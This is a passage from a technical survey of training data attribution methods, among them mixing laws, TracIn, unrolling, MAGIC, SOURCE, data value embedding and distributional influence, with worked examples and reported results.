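Mixing laws are fitted curves, so they don't explain why the loss on one type of text depends on the shares of all the sources. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers an explanation that treats each source as a long list of skills, ordered from the most to the least common. In this model, all sources share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each rare skill belongs to only one source.

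A model has room for a limited number of skills. If it learns the skills of source $i$ up to position $x_i$ on the list, the missing skills add $c_i x_i^{-b_i}$ to the loss on that source. The theory assumes that training divides the available capacity to minimise the total loss on the mixture, $\sum_i w_i c_i x_i^{-b_i}$. At the best division, a little more capacity would reduce this total by the same amount whichever source received it.

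In the simplest case, where every $c_i$ and $b_i$ is 1 and there are no shared skills, the capacity for each source is proportional to $\sqrt{w_i}$. If two sources each supply half the data, each gets half the capacity. Suppose a third source replaces half of the second source's data, so that those two supply a quarter each. The first source still supplies half the data, but it gets only 41% of the capacity, and the loss from its missing skills rises by 21%. The loss on a source can therefore change even when its share of the data stays the same.

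The second part of the theory concerns noise. Even when a model has enough capacity for a skill, it needs many examples to learn it accurately. The model improves more slowly on sources with harder skills, so the best mixture gives those sources a larger share than competition for capacity alone would suggest.

Dai and Zheng report that their theory fitted measured losses more closely than earlier laws, with fewer constants, and that they used it to find good mixtures for larger runs. The theory assumes that different sources never share rare skills, which is clearly too strict. On synthetic data the fit remained good even when sources shared up to 40% of these skills. But the theory can hardly account for code teaching a model something that helps specifically with mathematics.

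### Synergy estimated from existing models

Several studies have found that training on code improves mathematical reasoning. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, call it *synergy* when two sources together help more than the sum of their separate effects. A direct test takes four models, trained with both sources, with only $a$, with only $b$, and with neither. The same neutral text fills any gap. The interaction is

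$$m_{ab}-m_a-m_b+m_0$$

When the measurement is a loss, a negative result means synergy.

Hamidieh and colleagues estimated synergy without running this experiment. They collected 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training mixtures. They sorted the data into eight kinds, such as code, books and mathematics, and fitted a scaling law to results on 11 benchmarks. In the first version of the law, each kind of data speeds up or slows down improvement on a benchmark as training increases. The second version adds a term for every pair of kinds. This term is limited by the scarcer kind and is zero if either is absent. The largest positive estimates were for code with science and code with mathematics, and the clearest negative estimate was for mathematics with books.

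These estimates are associations, as Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge. Developers choose a data mixture together with an architecture, a training recipe and a way of cleaning the text. If the teams that used more code and mathematics also trained their models better, the law's estimate of the data's effect would include the benefit of the better training. This is *confounding*, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

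The mixtures also vary too little to separate the effects of the 28 pairs formed by the eight kinds of data. Two underlying directions account for 95% of the variation among the mixtures, and mathematics never made up more than a few percent of the training data. Adding the pairwise terms raised the typical share of variance explained in models left out of the fit only from 90.6% to 91.2%. The exponential law of Ye and colleagues, extended to include model size and training length, reached 91.0% without pairwise terms, though it did much worse on some benchmarks.

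Thirty of the 52 models come from a project that deliberately varied the data, which makes those comparisons more reliable. Some of its mixtures leave out code, and others leave out both code and mathematics, but no listed mixture leaves out only mathematics. The project therefore lacks one of the four models needed to measure the interaction between code and mathematics.

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models on the mixtures that their law predicted would be best and worst for each of three benchmarks. For programming, the predicted best mixture was 50% mathematics and 40% code, and the predicted worst was 50% books and 40% encyclopedia text. The table shows the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte, where lower is better.

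| Benchmark | Parameters | Equal shares | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| Programming | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| School mathematics | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| School mathematics | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| Following instructions | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| Following instructions | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

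The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. However, equal shares beat the predicted best mixture for following instructions in the smaller model, and the predicted worst mixture for school mathematics beat equal shares in the larger one. The predictions used only the effects of single sources, so these controlled runs don't test the pairwise estimates.

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) proposed *perplexity correlations*, a method that also uses existing models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The method checks, across many models, whether those with lower perplexity on a source also score higher on a benchmark, and it favours the sources for which this correlation is strongest. Researchers can therefore select data without training new models or knowing what the existing ones were trained on. But a model may predict a source well because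 it was trained on similar text or because it is a better model overall. Researchers can use the correlation to find promising sources, but they still need a controlled training run to find out whether those sources help.

### Do the effects of sources add up?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, report that the effects of sources are nearly additive, which seems to conflict with the evidence for synergy. They divided web text into 26 subjects and estimated the influence of each on several benchmarks to adjust the mixture during training. To test additivity, they created 254 variations of one mixture by multiplying each subject's share by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, then rescaling. For each variation, they compared the estimated influence of a 100-million-token sample with the weighted sum of the subjects' separate influences. The correlations were 0.845, 0.848 and 0.931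 on three benchmarks.

This result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues used a form of summed influence, which is additive by construction. Sampling differences and numerical approximations probably explain why the correlations are below 1. No model was retrained on the 254 mixtures, so the test could not detect interactions that develop during training.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on ten mixtures, using 500 billion tokens for each, and found a correlation of 0.789 between total estimated influence and average benchmark score. This suggests that the influence estimates are useful for choosing a mixture, but ten models are too few to establish that the effects are additive.

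Even if source effects are almost additive near one mixture, sources could still have strong synergy over a wider range. Suppose the benefit of two sources is proportional to the product of their shares. Increasing both shares by 10% raises the benefit by 21%, close to the 20% predicted by adding the separate effects. Doubling both shares quadruples the benefit, whereas adding the separate effects predicts a tripling. Removing either source eliminates the whole benefit, as with the two websites that were both needed for an answer. The variations in TiKMiX never removed a subject, and all the subjects were kinds of web text. Claims about synergy mostly concern more distinct sources, such as code and mathematics, and what happens when one of them is missing.

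Estimated effects and interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. In the earlier example, each extra quarter of code halved the loss above the floor. The second quarter therefore reduced the loss by less than the first, but the two effects were equal on a logarithmic scale. Hamidieh and colleagues converted all benchmark results to ranks and mapped the ranks onto a bell curve before estimating synergy. This makes benchmarks comparable, but it can create an interaction that is absent from the original losses or hide one that is present.

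## Following influence through the steps of training

Influence functions, datamodels and mixing laws relate the data to the finished model without using information about the training run in between. Several other methods use a record of the run, including which examples were in each batch and how each update moved the parameters, to trace an example's effect from the step that used it to the end of training.

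### Adding up the steps with TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simplest of these methods, TracIn. If each batch contains one example, any change in the test loss during a step is due to that example. The example's score is the total fall in test loss over all the steps that used it, so the scores of all the examples add up to the whole fall in test loss during training.

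Real batches contain many examples, so TracIn divides each step's effect using gradients. If the measurement $m$ is the test loss and the step is small,

$$m(\theta_t)-m(\theta_{t+1})\;\approx\;\frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla m(\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)$$

and each example gets its own term of the sum. The term is positive if lowering the loss on that example also lowers the test loss. In a network trained on handwritten digits, this approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step.

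Computing these terms for every step means replaying the whole run. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints and pretends that the model saw each example once at each of them:

$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla m(\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla\ell_z(\theta_{t_i})$$

This takes one gradient per training example at each checkpoint and no Hessian.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving 10% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs wrong labels. They ranked every photograph by its influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be high for mislabelled photographs. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half when they ranked by influence functions. But finding wrong labels doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing an example.

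The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model with one parameter starts at 0 and is trained on three copies of an example whose target is 1, one at a time. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5, so each update halves the distance to the target. The parameter therefore moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

| Copy | Fall in loss at its own step | Rise in final loss without that step |
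|---|---|---|
| First | 0.375 | 0.023 |
| Second | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| Third | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The first copy gets 16 times as much credit as the third because it came when there was most to learn. Yet skipping any one of the three updates leaves the parameter at 0.75. Without the first copy, the other two would have made up for most of its effect. TracIn describes how the loss fell in the actual run but leaves out how changing one update would have altered later ones.

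### The unrolling recursion

To include that response, give example $z$ the weight $1-\epsilon$ whenever it appears in a batch. The original run has $\epsilon=0$, and $\epsilon=1$ removes the example. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as $\epsilon$ increases from 0. Differentiating the update rule gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)$$

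where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ is the average Hessian of the batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if $z$ is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The response starts at zero. The last term is the push that the parameters no longer receive from $z$. The first term arises because the parameters are already slightly displaced, which changes the gradients of everything else in the batch by $H_t r_t$. At the end of training, $\nabla m(\theta_T)^{\top}r_T$ estimates the effect of removing $z$. This calculation is called *unrolling*.

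For an example that appears only once, at step $t$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla m(\theta_T)^{\top}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)$$

TracIn drops the whole product in the middle and takes the gradient of the measurement at step $t$ instead of at the end.

With one parameter, if the step size times the curvature is 0.1, each later update multiplies the effect by 0.9, and about 12% of it ($0.9^{20}$) remains after 20 updates. If the loss is flat, all of the effect remains. If the loss curves downward and the step size times the curvature is −0.1, each update multiplies the effect by 1.1, and after 20 updates it is about 6.7 times its original size.

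The effect shrinks where the loss is steep because later batches move a displaced parameter back towards the value that minimises their loss. An update's position in training therefore matters a lot in steep directions, but it doesn't matter in flat ones, where later batches don't move the parameter back. The order of the later batches matters too, because with many parameters the factors are matrices, whose product generally depends on their order.

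The recursion can run forwards or backwards. Mlodozeniec and colleagues run it forwards alongside training, which requires no stored history. However, each response is a list with one number per model parameter and follows only one example or one fixed group, so ranking a million examples would require a million lists. The backward method starts from the gradient of the measurement at the end of training and multiplies by the same factors in reverse order. One backward pass scores every training example for that measurement, but it needs the parameters from every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling by 2024 had only 300,000 parameters.

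### Differentiating through the whole run with MAGIC

*MAGIC* makes the backward pass practical for much larger models. It saves a small number of intermediate states and repeats parts of the training run to recover the others. The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Explaining one measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), offers a version that stores more states to avoid most of the repetition. For a run of 10,000 steps, this version would save on the order of 100 states.

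The predictions in *MAGIC* are far more accurate than those of earlier methods. *MAGIC* tested them by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining a small image network. Predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. For a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the alternatives did no better than guessing. The predicted changes were also about the right size, while the other methods' predictions were off by more than a factor of ten.

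MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but predicting the effect of removing data requires extrapolating from it, and the predictions become less accurate when a fifth of the data is removed. MAGIC also predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its individual examples, so it misses interactions between them.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each new measurement, so explaining 100 answers separately would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs. It also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change to an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point often fixes the problem, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

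Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a seven-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on text filtered to exclude dangerous biology. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them from a collection of hazardous material, and scored each token's influence on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Unlike the tests on random subsets, this experiment involved the kind of targeted removal a developer might want to make.

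### Approximating the run in segments with SOURCE

A cheaper approach is to divide training into a few segments and assume that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one. This is the idea behind SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps with step size $\eta$ multiplies any earlier effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. It also adds a new effect, equal to the example's average gradient divided by the number of training examples and multiplied by

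$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

The table shows the result for 100 steps with a step size of 0.1. The last two columns give the multipliers that an influence function would use, without damping and with a damping constant of 0.1.

| Curvature | Earlier effect kept | New effect multiplied by | Undamped influence | Damped influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
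| 0.01 | 90% | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | undefined | 10 |

In steep directions, the parameters have time to converge within the segment, so SOURCE agrees with the undamped formula. In flat directions, the parameters can move only as far as 100 steps take them, so the effect stays finite. Damping has almost the same result, which gives a reason to set the damping constant to about $1/(\eta K)$, a value that shrinks as training gets longer. A damped influence function is then roughly SOURCE with a single segment.

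The main experiments used six checkpoints in three segments. This takes six times as much computation as influence functions, or three times in a variant that averages the parameters within each segment. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on regression, image and language tasks.

SOURCE's advantage was clearest when the assumptions behind influence functions failed. In one test, where networks made only three passes through data with some corrupted labels or target values, TracIn beat influence functions and SOURCE beat both. In another, a network learned first from images in several domains, such as digits rotated by different angles, and then from images in a new domain. SOURCE could estimate how the first stage affected the final model by multiplying that stage's effect by the share that remained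 after the second. Influence functions had to treat the two stages as one pool of data.

Even so, SOURCE was much less accurate than MAGIC when Quirke and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The average rank correlation with 400 retrained models was 0.983 for MAGIC, 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for influence functions. Part of this gap arises because MAGIC predicts one specific run, while SOURCE predicts an average over possible runs. SOURCE also ignores where in a segment an example appeared.

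MAGIC and SOURCE both need intermediate states from training, but the developers of many open models release only the final one. For these models, outsiders can use the two methods only to study fine-tuning runs they carry out themselves.

### Keeping track of order with data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask the narrower question of what would happen if one example were removed from one particular update, with the rest of the schedule unchanged. Two identical documents can therefore have different scores if they appear at different points in training, whereas influence functions always give them the same score.

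Their method, *data value embedding*, approximates each batch's Hessian using its examples' gradients. Write $e_t(z)$ for the estimated shift in the final parameters when $z$ is missing from step $t$. With the step size scaled so that an update sums the gradients in its batch, the recursion becomes

$$e_t(z)=\eta_t\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)-\eta_t\sum_{s>t}\;\sum_{z'\in\text{batch }s}\big(\nabla\ell_{z'}(\theta_s)^{\top}\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)\big)\,e_s(z')$$

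The first term is the immediate effect of missing the update. The second subtracts the part of that effect that later examples make up for, and it is largest when their gradients resemble that of $z$. For example, an early document about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar documents follow.

The calculation works backwards from the last training step, using compressed gradients that the developer saved during training. After that, scoring an example for any new measurement takes a single product of two short lists of numbers. The method is therefore much better suited than MAGIC to answering many questions about one training run. For a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection, the stored results took up 171 gigabytes. An efficient version of influence functions needed almost the same space but processed training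 examples 16 times more slowly.

In that model, examples seen in a brief period at the start of training had a large effect on the final loss. The effect then dropped and slowly rose again towards the end. Wang and colleagues explain that gradients shrink quickly after the first steps, so later updates do little to erase what those steps did. Examples from the middle of training are followed by many updates of similar strength, which can erase their effect. Choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation.

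### Sharing credit within each step

Unrolling estimates what would happen without an example, while *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide the total fall in loss among the training examples. Computing Shapley values usually requires retraining the model many times. *In-run Data Shapley* avoids this by treating each update as a separate game among the examples in the batch and adding up each example's share over the run.

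Suppose a parameter is 1 away from its target, the loss is half the squared error, and a batch contains two examples that each move the parameter by 0.5. Either example alone would lower the loss by 0.375, and together they lower it by 0.5. Whichever example comes second lowers the loss by only 0.125, so the Shapley value of each is the average of 0.375 and 0.125, or 0.25. With very small steps, the two contributions would be additive, and the Shapley value would equal TracIn's term for that step.

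This handles redundancy within a batch but not between batches. Each game starts from the parameters the real run had reached, so the first of several copies still gets most of the credit, as in the earlier table. In-run Data Shapley needs no retraining, but its scores, like other Shapley values, are better for dividing credit than for predicting the effect of removing data.

### Where the errors come from

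Many of these methods assume the plain update rule, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), but most language models are trained with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and it sets the step by dividing the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. Removing an example therefore changes these averages as well as the parameters, and the changed averages affect later steps.

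Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They extended the efficient recursion of Wang and colleagues to track both running averages as well as the parameters, which triples the computation and working memory. They then tested the estimates on AdamW training runs, each time removing one example from one update, repeating the rest of the run, and comparing the measured effect with the estimate. The table shows rank correlations for the largest and smallest step sizes reported for each model.

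| Model | Step size | Recursion for SGD | Recursion for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, one billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
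| Llama 3.2, one billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) raises the same problem for in-run Data Shapley, whose original derivation also applies only to SGD.

Most of the remaining error came from treating the change in the parameters as linear, while rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. The linear approximation adds some error at each step, more when the step is larger, and this error accumulates until the end of training. The estimates ranked examples from the last few updates almost perfectly, even with large steps.

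These results are worrying for long runs, because every run in the table had fewer than 100 updates, while pretraining has many thousands, so errors would have far longer to build up. Wang and colleagues proved that the error stays bounded however long the run is, but their proof requires the step size to shrink in a certain way and other simplifying assumptions to hold.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that indicates, without retraining, which examples have unreliable estimates. In the digit classifiers, the formula's output had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the actual size of the error.

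When choosing training data, it may be best to estimate each example's effect only a short way ahead. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their estimated effect on the validation loss a fixed number of steps later (the horizon), and kept the best ones for each update. For the fully connected digit classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps with a step size of 0.01, 10 steps with 0.001, and 25 steps with 0.0001. Across four tasks, scores with short horizons matched or beat scores that covered the entire run. Short horizons miss long-term effects, but leaving these out did less harm than estimating them inaccurately.

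When a method uses only a few checkpoints, the choice of checkpoints is a further source of error because it can change which examples stand out, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out for TracIn. In the test on mislabelled photographs, an early checkpoint put more deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while a later one put more trucks there, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. In their digit network, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint did, because gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off.

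### When the learner affects its own data

All these methods assume that the later batches would have been the same without the example. This is false when a model's own behaviour determines what it trains on next, as in *reinforcement learning*, where a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. For example, when a language model trains on its own graded answers, an early update changes both the model and the answers it will later learn from.

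*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define how skipping one update would change the final model. In *replay*, the learner skips the update but then receives the same data as before. In *intervention*, the history up to that update is kept, and the changed learner collects new data. The two effects can even have opposite signs.

For example, suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines. Machine A always pays and machine B pays half the time. The learner becomes more likely to choose a machine that has just paid, and this increase is larger if the choice was unlikely. It starts with a 50% chance of choosing A. In the first round it chooses A and wins, which raises the chance to 80% under Rege's learning rule with a step size of 0.69. In the second round it chooses B and wins. Because this choice was unlikely, the chance of choosing A falls to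 11%.

| | Final chance of choosing A, same second round | Average final chance, new second round |
|---|---|---|
| With the first update | 11% | 82% |
| Without the first update | 20% | 58% |

In replay, the first win made the learner less likely to end up choosing the better machine. But if the second round can turn out differently, the same win makes the learner much more likely, on average, to end up choosing the better machine, mainly because it now tends to choose A again.

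Rege proves that the effect under intervention equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in future data. Replay effects cannot determine this correction in general, even if they are known for every possible continuation. An exact differentiation method such as MAGIC would have the same problem because it holds the batches fixed.

The logged data are enough if the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions, with known probabilities, and the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the changed learner might take. One can then reweight the logged outcomes to match the changed learner's choices. If the learner also affects the situations it meets or the rewards it receives in some unknown way, the logged data are not enough.

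## How data changes the spread of outcomes across training runs

Tracing influence through a sequence of updates explains one training run, but the same example may have a different effect in a run with a different seed. To learn the general effect of a subset of the data, we have to compare the results of many runs with and without it.

### Why one dataset yields many models

A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and chance helps determine which one a run reaches. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and the gradient of its loss is $\theta(\theta^2-1)$. The loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak at 0. If the steps are small, a run ends at the minimum on the side of 0 where it started. With starting values spread evenly between −1 and 1, half the runs end at each minimum, although they all use the same data.

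In a real network, the seed sets both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much these two sources of chance obscure the effect of a single example. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, with and without each training image. Ten seeds and the last five checkpoints of each run gave them 50 models with the image and 50 without it. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average leave-one-out effect differed from zero. The table shows the average p-value. An effect is usually called significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

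| Training images | Same starting weights, different batches | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.025 | 0.331 |
| Photographs | 0.487 | 0.692 |

Starting weights caused more noise than batches did, and more complex models were noisier. When only the batches varied, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model.

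An average p-value of 0.692 is oddly high, because p-values from a well-calibrated test average 0.5 even when nothing has any effect. The likely reason is that the test compares every model trained with the image to every model trained without it, including models that started from different weights. Differences between starting weights then count as noise, though they would largely cancel if the test compared only runs with the same starting weights. The test also treats the 2,500 comparisons as independent, which makes the p-values too low. They are therefore only a rough guide to how noisy the effects are.

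In the main digit experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that no gradient-based method, including influence functions, produced average estimates that correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. One method, which scores two examples by the angle between their gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 when the true effects had 0.331, so a score can be steady across runs and still be wrong. For the other methods, the pairs with the most variable scores also tended to have the most variable true effects, so repeating an estimate over several seeds can help show which results are too noisy to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for pairs with low noise, which were rare but appeared in most of their experiments.

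### Distributional influence

Nguyen and colleagues treat the spread between runs as a limit on what attribution can establish, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat it as something the data can change and attribution should therefore help explain. Let $P$ be the distribution of the measurement over seeds when training uses all the data, and $P_{-S}$ the distribution when training leaves out a set $S$. One version of distributional influence is the mean under $P_{-S}$ minus the mean under $P$, another is the same difference in variance, and the third is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

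With $K$ runs on each dataset, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute. Sort both lists of results from lowest to highest, pair them off in order, and average the gaps:

$$W=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|m^{-S}_{(k)}-m_{(k)}\big|$$

Here $m_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest result with all the data and $m^{-S}_{(k)}$ the $k$-th smallest without $S$.

Suppose one training point fixes a model's prediction at a certain input, so that every run predicts 0.5 there. Without that point, the data don't determine the prediction, and half the runs predict 0 while the other half predict 1. The average is still 0.5, so the mean influence is zero. The variance rises from 0 to 0.25, because every prediction is now 0.5 from the average. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.5, because every prediction has moved by 0.5. The table compares this case with three others.

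| Before removal | After removal | Mean | Variance | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run scores 0.5 | Half score 0, half score 1 | 0 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| Every run scores 0.5 | Every run scores 0.7 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% of runs score 1, the rest 0 | 30% of runs score 1, the rest 0 | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0.2 |
| Half score 0, half score 1 | The same halves swap scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most influential example can therefore depend on which comparison we choose. The Wasserstein distance detects any change in the distribution but doesn't show whether removing the data made the model better or worse. When every run either succeeds or fails, the mean is the probability of success, which determines the whole distribution.

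The Wasserstein distance is never negative, so chance differences between runs inflate estimates of it. If half of all runs succeed whether or not $S$ is in the data, the true distance is zero, but ten runs on each dataset will give an average estimate of about 0.18. An estimate from a few runs is only meaningful when compared with the distance between two sets of runs on identical data.

### Estimating the distribution without retraining

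Training $K$ new models for every candidate example would be far too slow. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead use unrolling, in three steps:

1. Train $K$ models on the full dataset with different seeds, and compute for each one the estimated change $\Delta_k$ in the measurement if the example had been missing.
2. Add $\Delta_k$ to the run's actual result $m_k$. The sum approximates what the same run would have produced without the example.
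3. Compare the $K$ adjusted results with the $K$ original ones, using the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose four runs give 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the estimated changes are −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1. The adjusted results are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 both times, but the variance rises from 0.025 to 0.065. Averaging the four changes into one score would have given zero. In general, the change in variance is

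$$2\,\text{Cov}(m_k,\Delta_k)+\text{Var}(\Delta_k)$$

The covariance is positive when removing the example raises results that were already high and lowers results that were already low. In the four runs, the covariance contributes 0.03 of the 0.04 rise. An analyst therefore needs to pair each run's estimate with that run's result.

Besides the one-dimensional regression mentioned at the start, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the UCI Concrete dataset, for predicting the strength of concrete mixes, and the MNIST handwritten digits. They identified examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean. The later, published version also applies the method to choosing which data to drop when training a vision transformer. Influence functions did this better when the selection used distributional influence. That is a good reason to use distributional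 influence for pruning, though a ranking can be useful even if the predicted distributions are inaccurate.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports a related test on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Removing the artworks that its attribution method scored highest and then retraining shifted the distribution of trained models more than removing the same number of artworks at random. The method therefore finds data that affect newly trained models as well as the original one. The shift could be in the distribution's centre, its spread or both.

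The entropy score in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also measures spread, but the spread is that of a statistical model built around one trained network, so it may differ from the spread between actual runs.

### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the same formula without assuming that the loss is convex (curved upward everywhere). They prove that unrolling converges to influence functions when training lasts long enough.

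We can see why by following the unrolling recursion near the end of a run. Once the parameters have settled close to a minimum, the Hessian $H$ and the example's gradient $\nabla\ell_z$ barely change from one step to the next. Averaged over random batches, the displacement $r_t$ that results from leaving out $z$ then follows

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\nabla\ell_z$$

Each step shrinks the old displacement in the directions where the loss curves upward and adds a constant push. The displacement stops changing when the two balance, which happens at

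$$r=\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives exactly the influence function. Whatever happened early in the run has faded away by then.

This argument only concerns the curvature around the minimum where the run ended. Elsewhere the loss can have other minima, peaks and regions that curve downward. Different seeds lead to different minima, so the formula gives a different displacement for each run. Adding each run's displacement to its result gives approximate samples from the distribution without $z$. This is the sense in which Mlodozeniec and colleagues call influence functions "secretly distributional". An influence score from one trained model is a single sample, so estimating a change in spread requires scores from several models.

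The argument also shows where the formula can fail. The formula assumes that the run settles, so it doesn't cover a model whose training stopped while the loss was still falling quickly. Random batches also keep the parameters moving unless the step size becomes small enough. Early displacements along a completely flat direction never fade, and the formula doesn't account for them, which matters if the measurement changes along that direction.

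A more serious limitation is that the formula describes how each minimum moves and ignores runs that would have reached a different one. In the earlier model, if removing one example changes the gradient from $\theta(\theta^2-1)$ to $(\theta-0.4)(\theta^2-1)$, the minima stay at −1 and 1, but the peak between them moves from 0 to 0.4. Runs that start between 0 and 0.4, a fifth of the total, now end at −1 instead of 1. The share that end at 1 therefore falls from 50% to 30%, and the average final value falls from 0 to −0.4. The removed example's contribution to the gradient was $0.4(\theta^2-1)$, which is zero at both minima, so the influence function is zero for every run even though removing the example changes where a fifth of them end.

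### Capabilities that only some runs learn

Runs of real language models can also split into distinct groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time.

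When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 models scored close to 0%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models were failing to answer in the required format. At 10%, the models formed two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. At about 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The extra questions therefore mainly raised the probability that a run learned to give a valid answer, and few of the models recovered much of the original model's knowledge.

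Accuracy can exaggerate such a split, because a model that is almost right scores the same as one that is far off. But the split at 10% also appeared in the loss, which changes smoothly, and a test for multiple clusters was significant at p < 0.001. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster across the same number of seeds, so an analyst who checked only that loss would conclude that the seed hardly matters.

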